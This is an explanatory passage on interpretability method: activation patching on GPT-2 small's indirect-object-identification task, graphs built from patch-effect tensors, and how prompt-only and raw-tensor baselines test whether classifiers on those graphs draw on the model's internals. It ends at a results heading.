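# Prompt-only and raw-tensor baselines for testing interpretability claims based on activation patching

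## From activation patching to a classifier's accuracy

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. One of their standard experiments, activation patching, copies a single internal value from one run of a language model into another and measures how much the output changes. Repeating this thousands of times produces large tables of numbers. Some researchers now convert these tables into graphs, train a classifier on the graphs, and report how often it correctly identifies the task or behaviour behind each one.

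Two comparison classifiers help interpret such a result. A prompt-only baseline uses the same labels, but its only input is the wording of the prompts. A raw-tensor baseline uses the patching measurements before they are converted into a graph. *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability* (Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri, 2026) is a good example because it compares both baselines with its own graphs.

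### The model and the task

Their main model is GPT-2 small, released in 2019. It is tiny by today's standards, but interpretability researchers still use it because earlier work has mapped so much of it.

GPT-2 small is a transformer that splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of 768 numbers, which then passes through twelve layers. In each layer, twelve attention heads carry information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, works on each position separately. Each head and MLP adds its output to the list of numbers at a position rather than replacing it. The running total is called the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes it as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream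 at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's best guess at the next token.

Attention in these models lets a position draw on earlier positions but not later ones. Only the final position therefore has access to the whole prompt, which is why *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) treats it as the natural place to look for a computation that depends on the full input. For the same reason, changing the tenth token of a prompt cannot alter anything at positions one to nine.

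The task is indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Interpretability in the Wild* with prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The simple rule of outputting the name that appears only once solves the task. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56 logits. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. The scoring presumably explains the gap, since ranking Mary above John is easier than ranking Mary above every other token.

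Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri print a different sample sentence, "Alice gave Bob a book. Bob thanked", where the expected answer, Alice, is not an indirect object. The rule about the repeated name still gives the right answer, but earlier findings about the Mary-and-John sentences may not hold for sentences like this one.

Wang and colleagues looked for a circuit, which is a subgraph of the model responsible for some behaviour. The graph's nodes are the model's components, and its edges are the connections between them. The circuit they found contains 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has already occurred, some steer attention away from the repeated name, and some copy the remaining name to the output.

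Usage varies around this core. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) uses "circuit" for the path through heads and MLPs that computes a behaviour. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, add that the subgraph should implement an algorithm a human can understand. Li and Subramani extract circuits from the same models at two levels of detail, first with heads and MLP blocks as nodes (234 to 1,188 per model), then with single MLP neurons (at least 229,376 per model). On any of these definitions, calling something a circuit means claiming that it produces the behaviour rather than merely accompanying it.

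### Activation patching

Activation patching needs a clean prompt and a corrupted one. Here the clean prompt is the Mary-and-John sentence. The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", giving "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which changes the right answer to John. Zhang and Nanda (2023) corrupt IOI prompts this way in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They prefer it to the other prominent method, adding random noise to a token's numbers, because the corrupted prompt remains an ordinary sentence of the same kind. The experiment then has four steps.

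1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output score, here the logit of "Mary".
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen place overwrite the activation with the stored clean value. Everything after that place is computed afresh.
4. Subtract the score of the corrupted run from the score of the patched run.

The chosen place is a node. In the experiments of Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri a node is the residual stream at one layer and one token position. Writing O for the output score and u for the node, the patch effect is

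E_u = O(corrupted run with node u patched) − O(corrupted run)

Suppose the logit of "Mary" is 15 in the clean run and 11 in the corrupted run, and restoring the clean value of the residual stream at layer 8, final position, raises the corrupted run's logit to 13.5. The patch effect of that node is 2.5 logits, out of a gap of 4.

In this example, the architecture alone determines the effect of patching two kinds of node, so the informative nodes are the others. Patching any position before the second "John" has exactly zero effect, because the two prompts, and therefore their activations, are identical up to there. Patching the final position after the last layer recovers the whole gap of 4, because the logits at that position depend on nothing else.

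How much a patch effect means depends on several choices, including the direction of patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that moving clean values into a corrupted run, as above, is not interchangeable with moving corrupted values into a clean run. Suppose a component C works only when both A and B give it the right input. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run changes nothing because B is still wrong, so A looks irrelevant. Corrupting A in a clean run would stop C from working and reveal that A matters.

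Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri use only the target token's logit as the output score. A component that raises the logits of all names by the same amount would get a positive patch effect on that score, even though it doesn't help the model choose between Mary and John. Taking the difference between the two names' logits cancels such contributions, which is one reason Zhang and Nanda recommend it. Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend it partly for this reason, but add that the single logit tends to work in practice.

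The choice of corruption matters most for what follows. A positive patch effect identifies only activations that deal with the difference between the two prompts. If the corrupted prompt swaps the roles of Mary and John, patching traces where the model represents which of them is the indirect object. If it replaces the second "John" with "Alice", so that no name repeats, patching traces the detection of the repetition. Zhang and Nanda found that even swapping a name instead of adding noise to it changed which heads were flagged for the same model and task.

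### The patch-effect tensor

Each patched run gives one number, so researchers repeat the measurement at every node and for many prompt pairs. The resulting table is the patch-effect tensor. The table below uses invented numbers for four nodes and four prompt pairs built like the Mary-and-John pair, with "to" as the final token.

| Prompt pair (invented data) | First name, layer 6 | Repeated name, layer 6 | Final "to", layer 3 | Final "to", layer 9 |
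|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | −0.1 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 3.0 | −0.3 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 2.8 |
| Mean | 0.0 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 3.0 |

The real tables are much larger. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri give 120 nodes for GPT-2 small, which corresponds to twelve layers and ten token positions, and they generate 100 prompt pairs at a time. That makes 12,000 patched runs for one table. (The count of 120 does not fit all of their data: their heatmaps for two of the three IOI corruptions cover eleven positions, which would make 132 nodes.)

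They build a separate table for each slice, which is a combination of a task and a way of corrupting its prompts. The slice is also the label the classifier has to predict. Their three IOI slices are a name swap, which replaces one name with a distractor; "abba", which exchanges the two names; and a second-subject swap, which replaces the subject of the second sentence. They later add slices from other tasks, but the main comparisons set one IOI corruption against another. Success in those comparisons shows that a classifier can distinguish two corruptions of the same task, but not that it can distinguish two tasks, let alone two circuits.

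The slices look different in the unprocessed data. The two researchers averaged over eight prompt pairs for each corruption and found that the second-subject swap produced positive effects mostly at early token positions and at the last two tokens, while abba shifted the large effects towards the middle of the prompt. The largest mean effects were around 5.5 logits for abba and 1.25 for the second-subject swap. Part of this difference is expected because the corruptions change different words, and no effect can appear before the first changed token.

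### Turning a slice into a graph

A table of 120 columns shows how much each node matters but leaves the relations between nodes implicit. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri make these relations explicit by drawing a graph for each slice. The graphs all have the same nodes and differ only in their edges.

Their main construction is the co-influence graph, in which the weight of an edge between two nodes is the Pearson correlation of their patch effects across prompt pairs. In the invented table, the effects of the repeated name at layer 6 and the final token at layer 9 have a correlation of 0.99, so a strong edge joins them. The final token at layer 3 never has an effect larger than a third of a logit, but its correlation with the repeated name is −1, so the edge between them is even stronger. Because correlation ignores the size of the effects, a node that barely affects the output can be as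 well connected as one that nearly restores it. The first name's effect is always zero, so its correlation is undefined, and a program has to assign a value by convention.

Correlation also has no direction, so Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri set the direction of edges by letting them run only from lower layers to higher ones and, within a layer, from earlier tokens to later ones. They say this makes the graphs respect the flow of information through the transformer, but it does so only partly. The rule allows an edge from the final token at layer 3 to the repeated name at layer 6, although attention cannot carry information from the end of a prompt back to its middle. It also allows edges between two positions at the same layer, which cannot influence each other. In a graph of twelve layers and ten positions, 3,630 of the 7,140 node pairs have a possible route from the first node to the second.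 An edge between any of the other 3,510 pairs can show only that two effects vary together.

Two nodes may vary together because something else drives both. Some prompt pairs simply have a wider gap between the clean and the corrupted logit, for instance, and a wide gap will tend to enlarge the effects of many nodes at once. The partial-correlation graph is meant to deal with this. Its edge weight is the correlation that remains between two nodes after one removes what the other nodes can predict linearly. With a single third node z, the formula is

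r(u,v given z) = (r_uv − r_uz · r_vz) / √((1 − r_uz²)(1 − r_vz²))

If u and v correlate at 0.72, but u correlates with z at 0.9 and v with z at 0.8, the numerator is 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0 and the edge vanishes. With 120 nodes, the same calculation uses the inverse of the covariance matrix, P = Σ⁻¹, and the weight becomes −P_uv / √(P_uu · P_vv). One hundred prompt pairs are too few to estimate a covariance matrix for 120 nodes well enough to invert it, so the computation needs a ridge term, a small constant added to the diagonal that stabilises the inverse but introduces some bias.

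Partial correlation can control for a shared cause that shows up in the other columns, but because it is still correlation, it cannot establish that one node acts through another. The paper defines direct-influence edges for that purpose, which require patching two nodes together. The number of runs grows with the square of the number of nodes, and the two researchers tested only selected edges this way.

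The last step prunes the graph by keeping only each node's five outgoing edges with the largest absolute weights, including negative ones. This leaves at most 585 edges. It also gives nearly every node the same number of outgoing edges, whether its patch effects are large or negligible, so any differences between slices' graphs must lie in where the edges go and in their signs and weights.

### From the graph to an accuracy

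Each slice yields one graph, so comparing two slices would give only two graphs, too few to train a classifier. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri therefore build 32 training graphs per slice, each from a random sample of prompt pairs, drawn with replacement and equal in size to 75% of the available pairs. They build another 32 graphs per slice for testing, from prompt pairs not used for training. To compare two slices, the classifier trains on 64 graphs and is tested on 64 others, and chance accuracy is 50%.

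Most classifiers need a list of numbers rather than a graph. A feature map is a rule that turns a graph into such a list, and the paper compares several.

- Edge slots reserve one number for every ordered pair of nodes, 14,280 in all, and fill it with the edge's weight, its sign, or simply a 1 if the edge exists.
- Weisfeiler–Lehman subtree features give each node a label, repeatedly replace that label with a code for the node and its neighbours, and count how often each code occurs.
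- Spectral features summarise the overall shape of the graph in 96 numbers, computed from the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix that describes its connections (the graph Laplacian).
- Graphlet features count small patterns of three connected nodes and come to 38 numbers.

These features differ in how much they retain about which node is which. Edge slots retain all of this information, because a given slot, such as slot 4,017, refers to the same two places in the model in every graph. Spectral and graphlet features discard most of it, so a graph with the same shape in a different part of the model could produce similar numbers.

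*Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning*, a survey of the Weisfeiler–Lehman method, explains that after k rounds a node's label captures some of the structure within k steps of it, and with coarse starting labels the label counts describe local shape. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri, however, start from labels that encode layer, token position and component type. With only residual-stream nodes, each node in a graph therefore starts with a unique label. After one round, two graphs share a code only if the same node has exactly the same neighbours, with the same signs, in both, so changing one edge at that node is enough to give it a different code. This probably helps to explain why there are about 18,500 distinct codes.

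The classifier is a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. It needs only a measure of similarity between examples, called a kernel. The linear kernel multiplies two feature lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The RBF kernel uses the distance between the lists and allows curved boundaries. *A Survey on Graph Kernels* (Kriege, Johansson and Morris, 2019) describes graph kernels as an established technique for classifying graphs. The same general approach has also been used outside patching. Zhao and colleagues train a different kind of classifier on features of graphs drawn from a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to recognise faulty steps in its reasoning.

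The final result is a single percentage, the classifier's accuracy. Suppose it is close to 100, and the two slices are variants of the Mary-and-John example. One replaces the second "John" with "Mary", and the other replaces the opening "Mary" with "Alice". Every patch effect before the tenth token is exactly zero in the "John" to "Mary" slice, while effects can begin at the second token in the "Mary" to "Alice" slice. The classifier could separate the graphs by that trace of the wording, and anyone could do as well from the prompts alone. Or the wording might not help, but the average patch effects might differ so much between the slices that the 120 columns are enough and the edges add nothing. Or the relations between nodes might hold information that neither the prompts nor the separate effects supply. The accuracy would be the same in each case, so telling them apart requires another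 test.

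## Building a prompt-only baseline and balancing the prompts

A prompt-only baseline needs no patched runs, and its text classifier trains in seconds on a laptop. Most of the work is figuring out which features of the generated prompts might reveal the label.

The idea comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or leaves it open. To create SNLI, a dataset of more than half a million such pairs, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each of the three labels. In 2018 two groups trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, the classifiers should have done no better than guessing, and always guessing the most common label gives 34.3% accuracy on SNLI. But Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts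 in Natural Language Inference Data*, predicted 67.0% of SNLI's test labels correctly. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, reached 69.0% and beat the most common label on six of the ten datasets they tried. The classifiers could do this because many crowd workers had taken shortcuts, such as writing contradictions with words like "not" or "nobody", or making a hypothesis neutral by adding a purpose or a cause, which also made it longer. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still finds such patterns, and reports that simple word features predict with more than 78% accuracy whether a hypothesis-only model will be confident in its answer.

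### Listing the cues

The baseline should receive everything that went into the patch effects except the model. For activation patching this means the clean prompt, the corrupted prompt and the target word, since each patch effect depends on all three. The next step is to go through the prompt generator and write down every property that might differ between the slices:

- word counts, such as how often the target name and the other names occur;
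- length, counted in tokens because patching happens at token positions and a tokenizer may split a rare name in two;
- position, including the order of the names, the first token at which the clean and corrupted prompts differ, and how many tokens differ in total;
- vocabulary, meaning names, verbs or objects that only one slice uses;
- template, the sentence frame into which the generator inserts the names.

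For vocabulary, Poliak and colleagues use a simple ratio. For a word w and a label l,

p(l given w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

If "Carol" occurs in 40 prompts and all 40 belong to one slice, the ratio is 1, and the word alone is enough to identify the slice. The same count works for templates.

Labels can also leak through information that accompanies the prompts. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) trains probes (classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input) to predict how small models will respond to factual questions. One of the text baselines uses only word frequencies. Others add, in turn, engineered features, the question's subject area and a category for its expected difficulty. Kazei drops the category when the label is whether the answer postdates the model's training data, because the category and the label are then the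 same.

### Training the baseline and making it stronger

The text classifier must use the same task, labels and train/test split as the classifier it checks. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) does this for classifiers that recognise types of reasoning step, and also matches the class balancing. Its results are a reason to compare class by class. The hidden-state classifiers did better than the text classifiers in aggregate for all three models, but the text classifiers did slightly better on decomposition steps, which tend to use stock phrases.

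Near-copies of a prompt must not appear in both the training and test sets. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) uses prompts from XSTest, a test suite whose safe and unsafe requests deliberately share alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" has an unsafe counterpart about killing a person. The paper keeps each type of safe prompt in the same set as its unsafe counterpart and tests only on types absent from training. For IOI, the equivalent is to hold out whole templates and sets of names.

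A patch-effect graph summarises many prompt pairs, so the text baseline should also summarise those pairs, for instance by averaging each cue over them. Suppose a cue is normally distributed with the same spread in both slices and identifies the slice of a single prompt 55% of the time. Its average over 50 independent prompts from the same slice would identify that slice about 81% of the time. A graph classifier that uses groups of prompts therefore has an advantage over a text classifier that uses single prompts, for reasons unrelated to the model's internals.

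Tuning can also bias the comparison. Kazei compares the best of 29 layers with the best of four text baselines, and warns that this can produce a margin of a point or two even if the hidden states contribute nothing. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids the problem by choosing the layer using only the training data. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) tunes the penalty on large weights separately for each of three text baselines. The chosen values range from 1 to 1,000, so a shared default would have weakened some of the baselines. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri try twelve combinations of graph features and kernels on their main benchmark, and compare them with one text classifier that uses six features.

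Hand-picked cues cover only what the researcher thought of, so the next step is to add general-purpose text features. The usual starting point is TF-IDF, which gives each word in a prompt a weight:

weight = (occurrences in this prompt) × log(number of prompts / number of prompts containing the word)

A word that occurs in every prompt gets a weight of zero, and a rare word gets a high one. A linear classifier then learns which words predict each label. Using short sequences of words or characters instead of single words preserves some information about order. Several versions are worth trying because the best one is hard to predict. Tsatsos measures performance as AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Single words reached 0.679, adding pairs of adjacent words gave 0.680, and sequences of three to five characters gave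 0.728.

A stronger baseline uses sentence embeddings, which come from a separate network trained to give texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. Embeddings do not always help much. On 220 questions with misleading wording, *Structured but Silent* (2026) reports about 62% accuracy both for an n-gram classifier, which uses short word sequences, and for embeddings from the E5 model. A still stronger baseline is a language model that receives a few labelled prompts and labels the rest. Unlike word counts, it can compare names across sentences.

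### Counting names in the IOI prompts

Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri define their corruptions only in words. The following prompts apply those definitions to their sample sentence, "Alice gave Bob a book. Bob thanked", with Alice as the target and Bob as the distractor.

| Slice | Corrupted prompt (illustrative) | "Alice" | "Bob" | Names changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| name_swap | Carol gave Bob a book. Bob thanked | 0 | 2 | 1 |
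| abba | Bob gave Alice a book. Alice thanked | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| second_subject_swap | Alice gave Bob a book. Alice thanked | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The main benchmark compares name_swap with abba, which can be told apart by counting how often the target name appears. (Carol might replace a different name in the real prompts, but adding a new name can never produce two Alices.) A linear classifier using six surface cues reached an accuracy of 1.000 in all three runs, the same as the best graph features. Perfect accuracy on this benchmark therefore cannot show that a classifier needed information from inside GPT-2.

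General text features might have missed the problem. If the generator draws all names from one list, "Carol gave Bob a book. Bob thanked" and "Bob gave Alice a book. Alice thanked" have the same form: one name, then a second name that appears twice. The difference is visible only to someone who knows that Alice is the target. A TF-IDF classifier trained on the corrupted prompts alone could therefore score close to chance, so the hand-picked cues are worth keeping even after adding stronger text features.

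Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri recognised the confound and added a surface-balanced pair, abba against second_subject_swap. Both corrupted prompts contain the target name twice and the distractor once. The accuracy of the surface cues fell to 0.550 ± 0.089, where the second number is the standard deviation over three random seeds, while the best graph features stayed at 1.000. (Balance is easy to lose again: when the two researchers mixed slices from three task families, the cues rose to 0.763, with chance at 0.25.)

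### How balanced is the balanced pair?

The drop from 1.000 to 0.550 shows that name counts no longer reveal the slice. It is harder to tell whether the wording still does, partly because Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri do not list their six cues.

The surface-cue classifier's accuracy was 0.550, so it must have had a different test set from the graph classifiers. Each graph classifier was tested on 64 graphs per run, so its average accuracy over three runs must be a multiple of 1/192, and the multiples nearest to 0.550 are 0.547 and 0.552. The surface-cue classifier was presumably tested on single prompts. If so, it had to classify prompts one at a time while the graph classifiers used summaries of many, and a faint cue left in the prompts would have given it an accuracy indistinguishable from chance.

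The length of the prompts is also unclear. The published heatmaps cover eleven token positions for abba but only ten for second_subject_swap. Going by their definitions, the two corrupted prompts contain the same words in a different order, so with the same names and templates they should be about equally long. GPT-2's tokenizer treats a name at the very start of a text differently from the same name after a space, which might explain a difference of one token. The classifiers for GPT-2 small use only ten positions, so either one position was dropped from the eleven-token prompts or the classifiers used different prompts from the heatmaps. However, the comparison of name_swap with abba in DistilGPT-2, a six-layer relative of GPT-2 small, has 66 nodes, which corresponds to eleven positions.

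If prompt length differed between the slices by just one token, a single node could separate them. Suppose the program keeps the first ten positions of every prompt. In a ten-token prompt, the tenth position is the final token, where patching after the last layer recovers the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs. In an eleven-token prompt, it is the second-to-last token, where the same patch has no effect on the output. If length did differ systematically and was among the six cues, the surface-cue classifier should have scored close to 1.000, so at least one of those conditions is false. Counting token lengths in each slice would show which.

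Even when the prompts have equal lengths, their names are in a different order. In the table, the names are Bob, Alice, Alice in the abba prompt and Alice, Bob, Alice in the second_subject_swap prompt. If every clean prompt follows the sample's pattern, the slice is always second_subject_swap when the first and last names match. This rule cannot be applied using name counts alone. With randomly drawn names, neither the first name nor the last name predicts the slice by itself.

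Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a dataset to show this weakness. They put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis. Code word A in the premise was paired with B for entailment, F for contradiction and D for neutral, and other premise code words reused B, D and F in different roles. A classifier that saw only one of the two sentences could not beat chance, but the two code words together always determined the label. They found a milder case in a real dataset, SNLI, where a hypothesis-only classifier scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, correcting 15% of its earlier errors. Similarly, the 0.550 rules out a shortcut through six particular cues but provides little evidence about combinations of them.

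The order of the names also affects the patch effects, regardless of what GPT-2 has learned. The second-subject swap leaves the first six tokens of the sample sentence, "Alice gave Bob a book.", unchanged, so their patch effects are all zero, as they would be in an untrained transformer. Under abba, effects can begin at the first token. (In the published heatmaps, name_swap has positive effects at early positions; Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri describe those of second_subject_swap only as weaker but still structured.) A block of nodes with zero effect in one slice might also explain why the spectral features, which summarise only the overall shape of a graph, score 0.500 on the historical pair but 1.000 on the balanced one.

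Better balancing is possible. Gururangan and colleagues warn against simply deleting the examples that a shortcut solves. If one removes all contradictions containing "no", the word then points to the other two labels. They suggest balancing the cue across labels instead. For the order of names, this takes a second template, "Bob received a book from Alice. Bob thanked", again with Alice as the target. The two corruptions now swap patterns:

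| Template | abba | second_subject_swap |
|---|---|---|
| gave | Bob, Alice, Alice | Alice, Bob, Alice |
| received from | Alice, Bob, Alice | Bob, Alice, Alice |

With equal numbers of each template, the rule about the first and last names falls to 50%, and the name counts still match. This makes the shortcut harder but doesn't remove it, because a text classifier could still combine the order with the verb. Balancing can't remove the difference in how many names change, because that difference defines the two slices. Abba changes three names and the second-subject swap changes one, so a baseline that receives both the clean and the corrupted prompt can count the changes.

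### Why text can always win in principle

This is an instance of a general objection to the whole comparison. For a fixed model, the activations are a function of the prompt: the same prompt always produces the same numbers. Patch effects are likewise a function of the clean prompt, the corrupted prompt and the target word. Write X for this text, A for the activations or patch effects, Y for the label and I for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The data-processing inequality then says

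I(A; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

When two slices are equally common, a prompt's slice label carries one bit of information. The prompt's text already contains all of it, so no measurement inside the model can add more. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) applies this limit, the data-processing inequality, to probes. The inequality seems to make comparing text with activations pointless.

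Real classifiers do lose, however, because they can use only some of the information in their input. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) makes this point about neural networks in general. Later layers contain no more information about an image than earlier ones, but they arrange it so that a linear classifier can use it. *Conditional probing* (2021) therefore replaces mutual information with usable information as the goal of probing. For a chosen family of classifiers, such as all linear ones, usable information is how much access to the input lowers the best classifier's average surprise, where surprise is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label.

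In the balanced IOI pair, for example, the best guess without any input gives each slice a probability of 0.5, a surprise of one bit. A linear classifier on name counts can do no better because the counts are identical, so its usable information is zero. On the same prompts, a classifier that can check whether the first and last names match gives the correct slice a probability of 1. Its surprise is zero, so its usable information is one bit.

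A prompt-only baseline therefore compares what two limited classifiers can extract, so the result can only be interpreted alongside a description of both. If a linear classifier on patch effects beats a linear classifier on six word cues, this suggests that something between the text and the patch effects made the label easier to extract. For activations, this is the model's computation, but for patch effects it may also be the design of the experiment, as with the zeros before the first changed token. The gap should shrink as the text classifier becomes stronger, and a large enough language model trained on the prompts could close it completely. The patch effects could still be useful in that case, but only because the label is easier to extract from them.

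### Labels that depend on the model's behaviour

The comparison becomes more informative when the label is something the model does, such as refusing a question. If the model always picks its most likely next token, the label is still a function of the prompt and the inequality still holds, but the function now depends on the model's weights. A text classifier doesn't have those weights and can only learn from examples which kinds of question tend to produce a refusal. Activations come from the computation that produces the response.

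In Kazei's study, how much hidden states added to the best text baseline varied with the label. When the label was whether the answer would be correct, hidden states recorded before the first word of the answer added about three percentage points or less in Qwen3-1.7B, which is within the noise. Much of a question's difficulty is visible in its wording. For telling upcoming refusals from wrong answers, the hidden states added 7.4 points in the same model and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B, but the 2.2-point gain in Llama 3.2 3B was again within the noise. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) uses a related label, whether a safety classifier's verdict agrees with its operator's policy. In all six combinations of classifier and dataset, the share of missed unsafe items caught was at least 21.6 percentage points higher with the classifier's internal state than with text features.

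When a model writes out its reasoning before acting, its later activations depend on that reasoning as well as the prompt. *Why2Speak* compares probes with a TF-IDF classifier trained on the input text. The probes are only modestly better than the classifier before the model reasons, but much better afterwards. Comparing the probes with a baseline that receives only the original prompt cannot show whether this gain comes from hidden computation or from the written reasoning. Adding the written reasoning to the baseline's input would separate the two.

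The IOI slices are the less favourable case. The experimenter chooses the corruption before GPT-2 runs, so the label would be the same even if GPT-2 failed at the task.

### A cue in the text need not be a cue in use

A high prompt-only score shows that a shortcut exists, but a model with access to more information may not use it. Gururangan and colleagues thought that the language-inference systems of 2018 relied heavily on such shortcuts, because the systems were less accurate on examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. The best of the three systems they tested scored 86.5% on the full SNLI test set but only 72.7% on those examples. The difference fits their explanation, but those examples may simply be harder.

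Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested the claim more directly. They took examples that a partial-input or bag-of-words model had labelled correctly and rewrote the context so that the correct label changed while the other sentence stayed the same. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise set in a green field but follows from one set in the Sahara. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would repeat its old answer. RoBERTa, a language model trained on the original data, gave the new correct answer in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six kinds of label change in SNLI, and in 42% of cases for the sixth, neutral to entailment. A bag-of-words model with access to both sentences was correct on 16% of the SNLI edits. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that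 a strong partial-input baseline is only a warning sign.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) explain in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that a partial-input classifier is a different model from the one under suspicion, so its accuracy describes the dataset. To test the suspected model itself, they automatically replaced one part of the input with the same part of another random example and recorded how often the model changed its answer. Reliance on shortcuts varied across the ten datasets they tested. GPT-3 became less sensitive to the replaced part as it received more examples in its prompt, although its accuracy went up.

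The patching study's score of 1.000 from surface cues leaves open, among other things, whether the support vector machine trained on the graphs relies on traces of the name counts. An experiment in the style of Srikanth and Rudinger could test this. Every training prompt would begin with a short sentence about two unrelated people. In the test prompts, the names in that sentence would change so that both slices had the same name counts. If the classifier's accuracy then dropped to chance while GPT-2 still solved the task, the classifier had probably relied on the counts.

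The other question is whether GPT-2 uses name counts to choose between Alice and Bob. A classifier trained on its activations can't settle that, however well it performs. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) explains that probes can estimate how much information a model could extract from its internal representations, which is only an upper limit on how much it does extract.

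## Building a raw-tensor baseline and asking what the structure adds

A prompt-only baseline tests whether a classifier could do as well without any data from the model. A raw-tensor baseline is trained on the patch effects, so comparing it with the classifier shows whether the graph was necessary.

The data-processing inequality applies here too. The graph is a function of the patch-effect tensor, so it cannot contain any information about the slice that the tensor lacks. The graph can lose information, for instance when pruning removes all but five edges per node, but it can also make the remaining information easier for a simple classifier to use.

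### What counts as raw

Several inputs could reasonably be called raw.

- One patch effect per node, either from a single prompt pair or averaged over a sample of pairs. For GPT-2 small, this makes 120 numbers.
- The identity of the top nodes, with a 1 for each node among the k largest effects and a 0 for every other node. This removes the sizes of the effects and keeps only their locations.
- The whole table, with one row per prompt pair. A sample of 75 pairs gives 9,000 numbers. The order of the rows is arbitrary, so the classifier must give the same answer however they are shuffled.
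- Hidden states, meaning the activations themselves without any patching. At 768 numbers per node, one prompt gives 92,160. If a classifier does as well on these as on patch effects, the thousands of patched runs did not help it.

Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri report the first two. They list their raw baseline as having 120 dimensions, which fits either a single prompt pair or an average, but the scores suggest single pairs. Their top-node classifier averaged 0.9917 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.0118, which is exactly what 40, 40 and 39 correct answers out of 40 would give. That implies 40 test examples rather than 64 graphs, so this classifier, like the surface-cue one, probably used single prompt pairs. If the raw baseline did too, its task was harder than the graph classifiers' task.

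Some structured feature sets also include unstructured numbers, and the baseline should then receive those numbers too. Zhao and colleagues, for example, combine graph density and centrality with the average activation of the nodes and the probability of the model's final output.

### Making the comparison fair

The raw classifier uses the same labels, data splits, tuning procedure and grouping as the text baseline. If each graph summarises 75 prompt pairs, the raw input should be the patch effects averaged over those 75 pairs. Patch effects differ greatly in size between nodes, so it is worth standardising each column with a mean and spread computed only from the training data.

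Research on graph classification shows why equal tuning matters. In *Position*, Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers often tune a new architecture carefully but not the older ones they compare it with. They want every graph benchmark to include well-tuned baselines that process node features without the edges.

Errica, Podda and colleagues (2019), in *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification*, ran this kind of comparison on nine datasets. They tested five graph neural networks, which pass information along a graph's edges, and gave every model the same features and splits. On most of the chemical datasets, the baseline counted atom types and ignored the bonds between them. On three of the four chemical datasets, no graph network beat the baseline; on one of these, ENZYMES, the baseline scored 65.2% and the best network 59.6%.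 On the fourth, NCI1, the best network scored 80.0% and the baseline 69.8%. Atom counts alone were evidently not enough on NCI1, since even a baseline with 10,000 hidden units fitted only about 67% of the training examples, whereas one of the graph networks fitted nearly all of them.

Errica and colleagues point out that a tie could mean either that the task doesn't require the structure or that the graph model fails to exploit it. A clear win over a well-tuned baseline is easier to interpret.

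It helps to use the same classifier for every input. In *Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants*, von Moos, Alain and Rieck (2026) train XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, on features alone, structural descriptors alone, and both together, with the same tuning ranges each time. If the structural descriptors add nothing to the features, they conclude that structure probably plays only a marginal role in that dataset. *Understanding When Graph Convolutional Networks Help* (2025) instead compares a graph network with tuned logistic regression and attributes any gap to graph structure, although the two models also differ in how complex a boundary they can learn.

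The equivalent for patch effects is to train one classifier on the 120 effects, one on the graph features, and one on both. Adding thousands of columns can change a classifier's accuracy even if they are useless, so a fourth run could combine the 120 effects with random noise of the same dimension as the graph features.

### The results on GPT-2 small

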